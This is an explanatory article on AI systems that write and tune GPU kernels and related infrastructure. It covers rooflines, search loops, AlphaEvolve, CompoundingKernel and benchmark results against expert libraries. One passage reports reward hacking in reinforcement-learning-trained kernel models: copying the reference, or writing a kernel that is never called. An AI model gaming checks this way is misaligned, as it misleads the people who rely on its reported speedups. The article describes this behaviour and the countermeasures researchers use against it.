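# AI systems optimizing their own software infrastructure: kernels, compilers and cluster scheduling

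## The software between AI models and their chips

A large language model answers a question by doing arithmetic, mostly multiplying large matrices. This arithmetic runs on an accelerator, a chip built for the purpose, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a Google TPU. Several layers of software sit between the model and the chip. The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator (unrelated to operating system kernels). Compilers translate researchers' code into instructions the chip can run. Serving engines feed users' requests to a trained model, and cluster schedulers assign jobs to machines in a data center. For years engineers wrote and tuned all of this software by hand. AI systems now do part of the work, including on the software that trains and serves AI models.

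How much of this work AI models can do affects the pace of AI development, because faster kernels make training runs and experiments cheaper, and the resulting models may write even faster kernels. It also affects who can run AI, since a company with a large model currently depends on specialists who are hard to find. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes kernel engineering as slow work that requires expert knowledge of the hardware and does not scale. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveyed attempts to give such work to language models and did not find evidence that they can replace the specialists.

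### One request on its way to the chip

Before a user's question reaches a chatbot, a cluster scheduler has already found machines with free accelerators and started a serving engine on them. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, often does this job. Ray, another open-source project, spreads a single large workload over a cluster, and its developers are working on taking rack layout into account when placing cooperating processes.

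The serving engine receives the question. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) calls vLLM the most widely used open-source engine, and *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) traces a request through its code as of August 2025. The engine splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts the request in a waiting queue. It then repeatedly chooses requests for the next step, runs the model once for all of them together, and adds the new tokens to the answers. The first pass over a prompt, called prefill, handles many tokens at once. Each later pass, called decode, normally produces one token per request, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each pass. The engine saves its intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache. It allocates this cache in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and when the blocks run out, it may evict a low-priority request and recompute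 it later.

A model is a program written in a framework, usually PyTorch or JAX. A researcher can write a matrix multiplication in one line without specifying how the chip should do it, and a compiler fills in those details. PyTorch's torch.compile command calls a compiler named TorchInductor. According to Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026), TorchInductor turns the Python program into a fixed graph of operations, merges some of them and generates kernels. XLA compiles JAX programs and has a version for Google's TPUs. vLLM can compile the model at start-up, if the operator chooses, so that the kernels are ready when a request arrives.

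Compilers generate some kernels, but for the operations that take the most time, engines call libraries that experts wrote, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN or the open-source FlashAttention. Those experts may work in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs, which gives them control over threads and memory. Triton, a language embedded in Python, is easier to use because its compiler allocates memory and synchronizes threads, so the programmer mainly decides how to divide the data. Helion works one level above Triton and automatically tries many Triton variants of a kernel, which took 15 minutes or more per kernel and input size in Red Hat's tests.

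No single organization maintains this stack. The PyTorch Foundation hosts six projects, including PyTorch, vLLM, Ray and Helion. PyTorch alone received 4,415 commits (accepted code changes) in the second quarter of 2026, according to the foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. The labor comes largely from companies with a stake in the result. vLLM came out of the University of California, Berkeley, but all except two of the people Luu thanks for keeping its tests running work at companies. There are twelve of these companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google, Meta and Red Hat. OpenAI employs developers of Triton, including the engineer profiled in NVIDIA's *Thomas Raoux*.

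A single component can have very few maintainers. The June 2026 maintainer list from PyTorch (2026) has three active maintainers for optimizers. For distributed training, it has nine active maintainers and eleven who have stepped back. Triton's *Governance Structure*, from 2024, lists one person in charge of the whole AMD backend.

### Why kernels are hard to write

A GPU's main memory is large but slow compared with its arithmetic units. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from main memory. A GPU also has a very small amount of much faster memory, called shared memory, beside the arithmetic units. *FLAMIA* (2026) lists 232 KB of it in each of the 148 processing units of NVIDIA's newer B200. That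 makes about 34 MB for the whole chip, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. The programmer has to decide what goes into shared memory and when.

Much of the skill in writing a kernel therefore lies in fetching each number from main memory as rarely as possible. The basic method is tiling, in which the kernel cuts the matrices into blocks, or tiles, that fit into fast memory and does as much as it can with each one before fetching the next. By the textbook's formula, tiles of 128 by 128 allow about 64 operations per byte fetched and tiles of 256 by 256 allow 128, but the larger tiles use more of the scarce fast memory.

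Fusion combines several kernels into one. If separate kernels multiply two matrices, add a constant and apply a function to the result, the data goes to main memory and back between steps. A fused kernel does all three steps while the data is still on the chip. The best-known example is attention, which a language model uses to relate each token to the others. Its intermediate table has an entry for every pair of tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 million entries, or 200 MB at two bytes each, and the model needs many such tables. FlashAttention computes the table tile by tile and never writes it to main memory.

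Smaller number formats also cut the traffic, since a 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, but they add rounding error. To limit this error, the low-bit formats on recent chips attach a scale factor to each small block of numbers. *MpFA* (2026) explains that the kernel must deliver these factors along with the data, following rules that vary by precision.

When the chip changes, part of the tuning becomes useless. FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's peak, while *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), a redesign for that chip, reached 75%. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, doubled the speed of the matrix units and left other parts roughly unchanged. In each clock cycle, a processing unit on the B200, a Blackwell chip, does 8,192 matrix operations, up from 4,096 on the H100, but still only 16 exponentials, which attention needs to turn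 scores into weights. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that a tile of typical size takes the B200 1,024 cycles of matrix arithmetic and 1,024 cycles of exponentials. The matrix arithmetic would take 2,048 cycles on the H100, so the exponentials could run alongside it without adding time, but on the B200 they are as much of a bottleneck as the matrix arithmetic.

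The H100's matrix instructions also do not work on Blackwell, so the old kernel could not run there unchanged. The new chip has an extra memory for matrix results, which the programmer must allocate and free by hand. Zadouri and colleagues rebuilt the kernel to suit the new hardware, computing some of the exponentials with polynomials on other arithmetic units, and reached 71% of peak. The B300, a later version of the same design, does 32 exponentials per cycle, which presumably makes the polynomials much less necessary. Consumer Blackwell cards feed their matrix units in yet another way and need their own attention kernels.

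Compilers that search for good settings automatically reduce some of this manual work. Yu and colleagues point out that the compilers search only within a space of options that somebody designed beforehand.

### Two limits on any speedup

The roofline is a simple upper bound on how fast a kernel can run on a given chip. In the form that OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* uses, it reads:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

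Operations per byte means the amount of arithmetic the kernel does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Take an H100 and one layer of a model, a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights in 16-bit format. The weights occupy 134 MB, and reading them takes 40 microseconds. Processing one token requires a multiplication and an addition per weight, 134 million operations in all, so the kernel does one operation per byte. More tokens in the same batch share a single reading of the weights. Leaving out the much smaller traffic for the tokens themselves, the figures are:

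| Tokens in the batch | Reading the weights | Arithmetic at peak rate | Attainable speed (trillion operations/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 µs | 0.14 µs | 3.35 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 40 µs | 8.7 µs | 214 | 22% |
| 300 | 40 µs | 41 µs | 989 | 100% |

With one token, the arithmetic units are idle almost all the time, so optimizing the arithmetic won't help. Decode normally runs this way, at one to two operations per byte according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which is why serving engines batch requests so aggressively. From about 300 tokens, the chip's arithmetic rate becomes the limit. This threshold varies by chip, and *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes that the same operation can be limited by memory on one GPU and by arithmetic on another.

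The roofline also shows roughly how much faster a kernel can get. A kernel that runs at 75% of its roof can become at most 1.33 times as fast, unless it can do less arithmetic or move fewer bytes, as fusion and smaller number formats allow. The practical limit is lower, because an H100 usually reaches only 80% to 85% of its advertised peak, by the textbook's estimate.

Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, deals with the system around the kernel. If a fraction p of the total running time becomes s times as fast, then

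overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A large speedup for a single kernel means little without knowing what share of the running time that kernel originally took. Suppose a request takes 100 milliseconds, 30 of them in attention. Doubling the speed of the attention kernel cuts the total to 85 milliseconds, an overall speedup of 1.18x. Even if attention took no time, the other 70 milliseconds would remain, limiting the overall speedup to 1.43x. A 10x speedup on an operation that takes 2 of the 100 milliseconds saves only 1.8 milliseconds.

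### The work besides speed

Speed is easy to measure, which may be why so much research on AI and kernels is about it. The people who maintain the stack have at least six jobs:

- making code faster, for a given chip and given inputs
- showing that it is correct, so that the fast version gives the same answers as the slow one, within rounding, on every input it may meet (a proof would settle this, but in practice engineers mostly rely on tests)
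- integrating it into a framework or serving engine, where many models and settings will call it
- porting it to a new chip, another vendor's chips or another number format
- fixing it when something else changes, such as a library or a compiler
- operating it, which includes noticing a fault in a live system, finding the cause and deciding whether to undo a change

vLLM gives an impression of how much the later items weigh. The project accepted 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, and runs up to 266 test jobs to check them. Luu, who works on those tests, writes that a change which is fine on an H100 may fail to compile for an AMD chip or cost speed on a B200. For a while the same test would pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no related change in between. After hours of searching, the engineers would discover that FlashInfer, a kernel library from another project, had put out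 a new version and that the build had quietly picked it up. They now fix the exact version of every package and rerun the full tests whenever they update one.

Even so, tests did not catch everything. In May 2026 the project released version 0.20.0 and needed two emergency patches within days. One model no longer worked on Blackwell chips when split across several GPUs, and another ran much slower than before on NVIDIA's GB200. Nobody had run those models end to end on that hardware before the release. The project has since set up nightly runs for 17 combinations of model and chip. It now ships a release only if it passes the tests, speed measurements and accuracy checks.

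A 2025 fault at Anthropic involved nearly every layer described here. The company serves its Claude models on three families of chips, including TPUs. In December 2024, it noticed that its software on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable next token. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to number formats. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the XLA compiler moved some operations to 32 bits to save time, so the two parts of the calculation produced different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had been hiding a different bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which occasionally gave entirely wrong answers with some batch sizes and model setups.

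The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, and user complaints prompted the investigation. Engineers rolled back the change and worked with the XLA team on a compiler fix. They also switched to the exact method, which they had avoided for its slowness, after finding that it was no longer much slower.

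## How an AI system searches for faster code

An engineer tunes a kernel by changing something, running the new version, looking at the result and trying again. AI systems do much the same, but they can try thousands of versions, and a program judges each one. Of the six jobs listed above, making code faster suits this method best, because a computer can time each version and compare its output with that of a slower program that engineers already trust.

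### What the search optimizes

The task is a constrained minimization:

minimize T(k) over programs k, subject to k(x) ≈ r(x) for every input x that k may meet

Here T(k) is the running time of a candidate program k, r is the trusted reference program, and ≈ means equal within rounding. Shen and colleagues use a more general version for all infrastructure work, which replaces running time with cost and adds security and service requirements to the condition.

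No evaluator can determine a candidate's correctness or speed exactly. A kernel has too many possible inputs to test them all, and its running time varies with the machine, the clock speed and whatever else is running. The evaluator therefore estimates both from a few test inputs and a few noisy timings, sometimes using a simulator instead of the real system. Shen and colleagues point out that a candidate with a good score may still violate the requirements or cost more in use.

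The proxy's settings matter a lot. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, compares each kernel with the reference on five random inputs. With its original allowed error of 0.01, a kernel could return zero where the right answer is 0.005 and still pass. The evaluation in *The FM Agent* (2025) cut the allowed error to 0.0001 and, for steadier timings, raised warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and timed runs from 10 to 128.

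### The loop, step by step

```
archive = [starting program and its time]
while budget remains:
    parent, notes = select(archive)
    candidate = model.write(specification, parent, notes)
    if candidate does not compile: note the error; continue
    if candidate fails a test: note the mismatch; continue
    time, profile = measure(candidate)
    archive.add(candidate, parent, time, profile)
return the fastest program in archive
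```

The specification usually consists of the reference program, often a few lines of PyTorch, and the sizes and number formats of the inputs. The model reads the specification, an earlier program and notes on previous attempts, then writes a candidate, which can be a whole program or an edit to an existing one.

The system runs the checks that need the fewest resources first. The compiler rejects malformed code, and the tests reject programs that give wrong answers. The evaluator times only the programs that pass both, because reliable timing needs a chip with nothing else running on it. A profiler can then show where the time went, for example whether the arithmetic units were waiting for memory. The system then selects a program for the next candidate to build on. This doesn't have to be the fastest one, because a slower program may have a better design that still needs tuning.

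AI systems differ mainly in how they generate the next candidate program. A single agent can repeatedly revise its own code, an evolutionary search can draw on a large collection of earlier programs, and training can change the model so that it writes faster code from the start.

### One agent refining its own code

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave language models 250 PyTorch programs to speed up. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures. The benchmark's score combines correctness and speed:

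fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup greater than p) / (number of tasks)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 kernels right, 25 of those are faster than the baseline, and 5 are more than twice as fast. Then fast_0 is 60%, fast_1 is 25% and fast_2 is 5%. The score depends on the baseline. On Level 1, one attempt by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of tasks but beat torch.compile, which is meant to be faster than ordinary PyTorch, on 38%. torch.compile adds a fixed overhead, which makes up a large share of the running time for small kernels.

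In early 2025 even the best models beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of all tasks with a single attempt. Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether feedback would help. They allowed ten calls to the model per task, either as independent attempts or as ten rounds of revision with increasing amounts of information. On Level 2, the shares of tasks with a correct kernel faster than PyTorch were:

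| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0% | 4% | 36% |
| Ten independent attempts | 3% | 14% | not tested |
| Ten rounds, with the previous code | 0% | 7% | 44% |
| The same, plus errors and test results | 5% | 5% | 62% |
| The same, plus a profile | 4% | 6% | 72% |

DeepSeek-R1 doubled its score, and half of the gain came from seeing errors and test results. DeepSeek-V3 gained nothing from more information on this level, and it did better with ten fresh attempts than with any kind of revision. On Level 3, adding the profile lowered its score from 22% to 14%. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the value of feedback depends on the model that receives it. Even DeepSeek-R1 used some kinds of feedback better than others. Within ten rounds it found a working kernel for more than 90% of tasks on Levels 1 and 2, and almost all its remaining failures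 were wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues think this is probably because test results give less detail than error messages.

These models are long out of date. According to Yu and colleagues, a later system, CUDA Agent, beat ordinary PyTorch on 99% of Level 1 tasks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) notes that several groups independently found weaknesses in the benchmark's correctness tests. Its own results suggest that models rarely beat PyTorch's compiler on operations limited by arithmetic, though they can beat uncompiled PyTorch where fusing operations reduces memory traffic.

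### Evolutionary search over many programs

An agent that keeps refining one program can get stuck with a design that no small change will improve. Evolutionary search instead keeps many programs and builds on several of them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, from Google DeepMind.

The user marks the parts of a code file that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies a function that scores any version of the file. In each round, the system draws a program from its database to improve, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model responds with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. A small, fast model produces most of the edits, and a larger one occasionally contributes better ones. AlphaEvolve can test each new program in stages of increasing difficulty to eliminate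 poor candidates early. It then adds the new program and its scores to the database.

The database combines two older ideas from evolutionary computing. MAP-Elites sorts programs by chosen features, such as length, and keeps the best one in each category, so an unusual program can stay in the database even if a conventional one is faster. In an island model, several populations develop separately and occasionally exchange members. Both methods keep a single design from taking over too soon. Novikov and colleagues tested the system on two mathematical problems with the evolutionary part switched off, always giving the model the initial program, and results got much worse. They did not run this comparison on kernels.

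In one kernel experiment, Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the choice of tile sizes in a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini. Choosing them well for every matrix shape is hard, and Google's engineers had written a heuristic for it. AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, timing each candidate on real TPUs. The researchers collected matrix shapes from actual users, used half in the search and kept the other half to check that the result also worked on new shapes. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average. They report that this replaced several months of engineering time, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts it at weeks.

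The search could not break this kernel because it changed only how the matrices were divided, not the arithmetic. Novikov and colleagues protected the data center scheduler in a similar way. The new rule, which they evolved in a simulator, only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable. For FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve edited the compiled code. The researchers tested each edit on random inputs, and human experts then had to confirm that the final version was correct for all inputs. Limiting what a search can change leaves fewer possible errors to test for, but a narrow search also cannot find a new algorithm.

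AlphaEvolve's model also can't test an edit before submitting it. The University of Virginia's *Module*, a course page on coding agents, calls this the bottleneck in gaining the last few percent of a kernel's speed, since the model can't read a profile or fix a failed edit first. NVIDIA's AVO, from March 2026, replaces that single editing step with a full coding agent. AVO combines the population of programs with the kind of revision that helped DeepSeek-R1.

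The open-source imitation *OpenEvolve* (2025) appeared six days after Google announced AlphaEvolve. It has the same main parts: a component that builds prompts, a group of models, a pool of evaluators and a program database. An example configuration keeps 500 programs on five islands and runs for 1,000 rounds. One of its first demonstrations was a problem from Google's paper, packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program reached a sum of about 1.87, a version from round 100 reached 2.32, and the final program reached 2.634, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve.

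That last jump came when the evolved program called a standard numerical optimizer instead of placing the circles by hand. The developer had first restarted the search with a larger population and a new prompt that suggested optimization techniques. The account presents the idea as OpenEvolve's discovery, but the prompt's suggestion probably helped.

The project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also reports a 2.8x speedup for an attention kernel on an Apple M1 Pro, compared with a generic implementation. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system, which beat OpenEvolve and a third, ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budget. That margin is too small to tell how much the design of these systems matters.

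### Training a model on measured speed

Refinement and evolution leave the model unchanged, so findings about one kernel are lost unless the system saves them and includes them in a later prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many training problems, the evaluator gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This training has plenty of room to improve the model, since Ouyang and colleagues note that CUDA accounts for only 0.073% of a popular collection of training code.

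The reward has to combine correctness and speed. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), a fully correct kernel for Ascend chips receives a reward of 0.90 if it has no speedup, and the reward rises with speed to a maximum of 1.30. The evaluator times a kernel only after it passes every test, so the model can't trade correctness for speed.

With a scale like this, a slow but correct kernel already earns most of the reward. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes "lazy optimization", where a model produces correct kernels with trivial speedups, and the extreme case, where it copies the PyTorch reference, passes all the tests with a speedup of about 1.0x and learns nothing about kernels. Models trained this way are also prone to reward hacking, for instance by writing a kernel and never calling it. The paper's remedies include checks for cheating, a profiler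 in the training environment and a training objective closer to real speedup.

Revising code over several rounds adds another difficulty, because a poor early version may lead to an excellent later one. Yu and colleagues describe a model, Kevin, whose training gives earlier rounds credit for later results. *CUDA Agent* (2026) addresses the shortage of training problems by generating them at many difficulty levels. The model works on them as an agent, with automatic verification and profiling.

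*CUDA-L1* (2025) uses contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the model compares faster and slower kernels. It reports an average speedup of 3.12x across the 250 KernelBench tasks on an A100, with a peak of 120x. The median was 1.42x, so a minority of very large speedups accounts for much of the average.

A model trained to write kernels can produce a decent one for a new problem without a long search, which helps when there are many kernels to write and little time for each. For the hardest kernels, search with an unmodified general model has done better so far. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares published systems and finds that, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the results that match expert libraries or lead public rankings come from search with an unmodified model. The paper's own system uses this approach, but the competing systems it lists also support the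 finding. The two approaches are easy to combine, since a search can use a trained model.

### A thousand agents at once: CompoundingKernel

CompoundingKernel is an Amazon system that pairs a population of programs with agents that can test their own work. For each problem, an archive stores every correct kernel, its timings and the kernel it came from. A language model called the controller queries the archive, picks a kernel to build on or starts a new design, and writes a direction for each free agent. Each agent follows its direction, compiling and running its code on a B200 GPU, and normally stops at its first correct kernel. If the kernel passes every test, it goes into the archive. At the peak, more than a thousand agent sessions ran at once across all problems. All used Claude Opus 5.5, which did not change during the run.

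The archive keeps slow kernels too, so the controller can return to them. In one problem, a layer of a model in 4-bit format, the search had reached a speedup of 9.71x when the controller requested a new attention design. The first attempt reached only 1.52x. The next agent found that the kernel was running out of registers, the chip's fastest storage, and raised the speedup to 7.10x. Another agent moved the new attention into the best kernel at that point and reached 13.97x. The search eventually reached 27.36x, and 93% of the problem's kernels descend from the one at 1.52x. It is unclear how much returning to the slow kernel helped, since the best kernel from outside that family reached 24.87x with far fewer attempts.

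Qu and colleagues tested the system on SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from 124 real models. NVIDIA's site scores each kernel with

score = (t_b − t_s) / ((t_k − t_s) + (t_b − t_s))

where t_k is the kernel's time, t_b is the time of an optimized PyTorch baseline, and t_s is the shortest time the hardware allows. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 20, a kernel that takes 40 scores 0.8. Matching the baseline gives 0.5 and reaching the limit gives 1.

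On November 11, 2026, CompoundingKernel ranked first on all three public boards its team had entered, with average scores of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.91. The site accepted a correct kernel for all 235 problems. On the 209 problems of those boards, the kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the baseline (geometric mean), though two were slower. Qu and colleagues expect a smaller gain in serving engines because these already use tuned library kernels.

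In their own timings on Amazon's GPUs, they measured a speedup of 5.30x across all 235 problems, compared with 4.47x in NVIDIA's timings for the three public boards. Their figure was higher mainly because Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed, while the baseline times came from NVIDIA.

#### What the controller contributed

Qu and colleagues compared the controller with a coded tree search, in which a formula chooses the next kernel to build on:

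priority = speed / best speed + 0.7 × √(ln(n + 1) / (v + 1))

Here n is the number of kernels in the archive and v is the number of times the search has built on the kernel being scored. In an archive of 99 kernels, the best kernel has a priority of about 1.5 after nine attempts to improve it. A kernel half as fast that the search hasn't built on yet has a priority of about 2.0, so the search builds on that one first.

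When each had 24 hours, the language-model controller found a faster kernel than the coded search on 35 of 38 problems, by 14% on average. When Qu and colleagues compared the two after the same number of attempts, the controller won on only 15. The language model was therefore no better than the coded search's formula at choosing what to build on, and it won the 24-hour comparison because it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. The coded search waited for the slowest agent in each batch and left agents idle as it narrowed its choices, while the controller gave out new work as soon as an agent was free. A coded search that kept its agents busy might have done as well, but the team did not test one. The comparison used an early version of the system and ran each method once per problem.

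#### Measurements as the bottleneck

Early in the work, agents queued for GPUs that were only about 13% busy. Each agent locked a GPU for its whole turn, including the time it spent compiling on a CPU and the 12 to 15 seconds it took to start a command shell. The team moved compilation out of the locked period, cut the shell's start-up time to milliseconds and made profiling optional. The system then evaluated 3.6 times as many candidates per hour on the same GPUs.

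Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limits the search. This fits the evidence, since more agents would have made the queue longer. But they made several changes at once and never varied the number of agents, so the conclusion is plausible but untested. Requiring agents to consult reference documents that had been optional didn't help. Final speeds were about 2% lower across 233 problems, a difference that could be chance.

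Additional attempts also bring diminishing returns. The first 2% of candidates produced 81% of the total gain in score, although the rest determined many of the rankings on individual problems.

### What people still supply

In all these systems, people choose the problem, build the evaluator, provide some starting code and set the budget. The starting code has become the easiest of these to provide. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, customers need to supply a program that works but is not yet good enough. CompoundingKernel needs only the PyTorch definition of the operation, not a starting kernel.

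Defining the problem can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions, because they noticed some requirements only when a result violated them. The problem is easier to define for kernels, since the reference program already defines the right answer.

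The evaluator can still wrongly accept a kernel. On one CompoundingKernel problem, the fastest early kernel passed all of NVIDIA's tests with a 5.73x speedup, but the team's additional checks found that it gave wrong answers on some other input sizes. Fixing it reduced the speedup to 4.17x, and later versions reached 15.20x. For a while, the team's own scoring program also counted some incomplete test runs as correct, so the team had to downgrade the affected kernels.

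Amazon's agents ran the search on their own, but people built the early system, approved every repair to it during the run, and chose which kernels to submit. From October 25, people also used the public rankings to decide how many agents each problem got, moving agents to problems where CompoundingKernel was close behind the leader. Qu and colleagues do not disclose the size of their GPU fleet, so outsiders can't work out what the speedups cost.

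## AI-written kernels compared with expert code

The size of a speedup depends heavily on the baseline. In a 2026 contest, AI agents wrote a kernel that ran 7,970 times as fast as its PyTorch reference but only 1.12 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels. The first figure is so large mostly because the PyTorch version is badly suited to a GPU. Beating plain PyTorch is therefore weak evidence that AI can do an expert's work. It means more to beat a good library, and the best test is the handful of kernels that experts have spent months on.

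### The first results

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, gave the same kernel problem to AI agents and nine human experts. According to its *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat all nine experts. Across the whole evaluation, most of the agents' solutions didn't improve on the starting code. But the agents submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they could fail often and still find a good one.

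For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025), METR removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. An agent made up to 300 attempts per task on an H100. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it averaged a 1.81x speedup over plain PyTorch. Choosing the best kernel from any model raised the average to 2.01x. METR calculated that optimizing a PyTorch model this way would pay for itself after about 27 hours of use on an H100. Human engineers often charge thousands of dollars per kernel.

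METR concluded that its results did not imply that agents could automate kernel engineering. It estimates that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years making each model architecture run fast, roughly 100,000 times what the agents used. The tasks also involved only one GPU, fixed input sizes and no training. The agents' kernels were never as sophisticated as the best open-source ones, and the agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

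Also in 2025, a Stanford team published kernels that AI had written in plain CUDA, without Triton or NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. On an L40S GPU, some of them beat PyTorch's expert-optimized kernels, according to 4o4 AI's *Surprisingly fast AI-generated kernels we didn't mean to publish yet*.

Agents have since done what METR's could not. In March 2026, an NVIDIA agent improved on FlashAttention-4 and then adapted the new kernel to another kind of attention in about half an hour. METR's point about the five engineer-years is harder to dismiss, because most published results still each cover a single kernel on a single GPU.

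### Against optimized PyTorch

SOL-ExecBench, the benchmark on which CompoundingKernel leads, is harder than METR's tasks because its baseline is optimized PyTorch. *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reported results in May for WarpSpeed, a search system from the company doubleAI. After one day of search, its kernels were on average 2.24 times as fast as the baseline and beat it on 90% of the 235 problems. By November, CompoundingKernel had reached 4.40x on 209 of the problems. CompoundingKernel searched for longer, so the difference does not measure how much the models improved in six months.

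Such a search needs a fair amount of hardware. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used 27 B200 GPUs to run its agents on the same 235 problems.

Databricks, NVIDIA and MIT made their joint entry on the benchmark with a workflow called Kernel Design Agents. According to SourcePulse's *kernel-design-agents*, a person writes a task contract that sets out the goal, the constraints and how to validate a result. A coding agent then drafts and refines a plan, writes the kernel and checks it.

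Databricks also has its own system, Proteus, which generates kernels for the exact input sizes that a model meets in use. Databricks' *Achieving extreme efficiency through specialized GPU kernel generation* explains that the model fixes one dimension of a matrix multiplication, but the other depends on how many tokens the current requests contain, so a general kernel has to compromise between all these sizes. Engineers accept the compromise because they can't write a separate kernel for every case, whereas agents can. Some of the advantage that AI-written kernels have over library code therefore probably comes from specialization rather than better ideas. This still helps anyone who runs the same model all day, but the gain disappears when the sizes change.

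### Against a kernel library: the MLSys 2026 contest

The organizers of the FlashInfer AI Kernel Generation Contest, held at the MLSys 2026 conference, asked for AI-generated kernels that would beat FlashInfer on B200 GPUs. There were three tracks:

- a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer in 8-bit format, which sends each token to a few of many small networks
- DeepSeek's sparse attention (DSA), in which an indexer first picks the most relevant earlier tokens and a second kernel computes attention over those alone
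- Gated Delta Networks (GDN), an alternative to attention that keeps a running summary of fixed size

Entrants could let the agent work alone or steer it. The score for each operation was the average speedup over FlashInfer across many workloads, or zero if the answer was wrong on any of them.

A team from the University of Washington won three awards without writing or editing any kernel code, as Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*. The team used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The agents first wrote a correct version in Triton, then translated it into CUDA, then profiled and revised it. In the steered entry, a person gave directions, often a single sentence, such as a suggestion to use the chip's matrix units. In the autonomous entries, the agent chose its own strategy.

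The autonomous kernels took first place for GDN and third for DSA, and the steered ones took second for GDN. Kamahori and colleagues write that the steered entry finished behind the autonomous one, but they also say the awards were in different categories, so the two entries may have faced different competitors. Without running times, it is hard to tell whether steering helped or hurt.

A team at Baidu measured the difference directly and got the opposite result. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, compared kernels from agents under expert guidance with kernels from an autonomous search, using the same workloads and the same final tests. The speedups were:

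| Operation | Guided, over PyTorch | Guided, over FlashInfer | Autonomous, over FlashInfer | Rounds of autonomous search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA attention | 217x | 29.68x | 14.54x | 29 |
| DSA indexer | 494x | 18.05x | 3.81x | 20 |
| GDN prefill | 21,078x | 13.70x | 1.03x | 10 |
| MoE layer | 64x | 1.62x | 0.27x | 40 |
| GDN decode | 7,970x | 1.12x | 0.83x | 10 |

The guided kernels were faster on all five operations, by factors of 1.35 to 13.25. The autonomous MoE kernel ran about ten times as fast as PyTorch, which would have been an impressive result on KernelBench, but it took almost four times as long as FlashInfer's kernel.

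To guide the agents, the Baidu engineers built the evaluator, wrote profiling and testing procedures, and collected reference kernels from several libraries. They also decided which versions to keep. When the agents got stuck, the engineers switched between GPT and Claude models, changed the programming language or supplied another reference. The largest gains came from structural changes. For GDN prefill, the team replaced the main algorithm with one that processes the sequence in chunks and suits Blackwell's new memory. The GDN decode entry consists of four kernels and a dispatcher that picks one based on batch size.

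This comparison does not isolate the effect of guidance, because the autonomous side used a different search system, LoongFlow, and stopped after 10 to 40 rounds. Some of the gap may come from a weak or short search.

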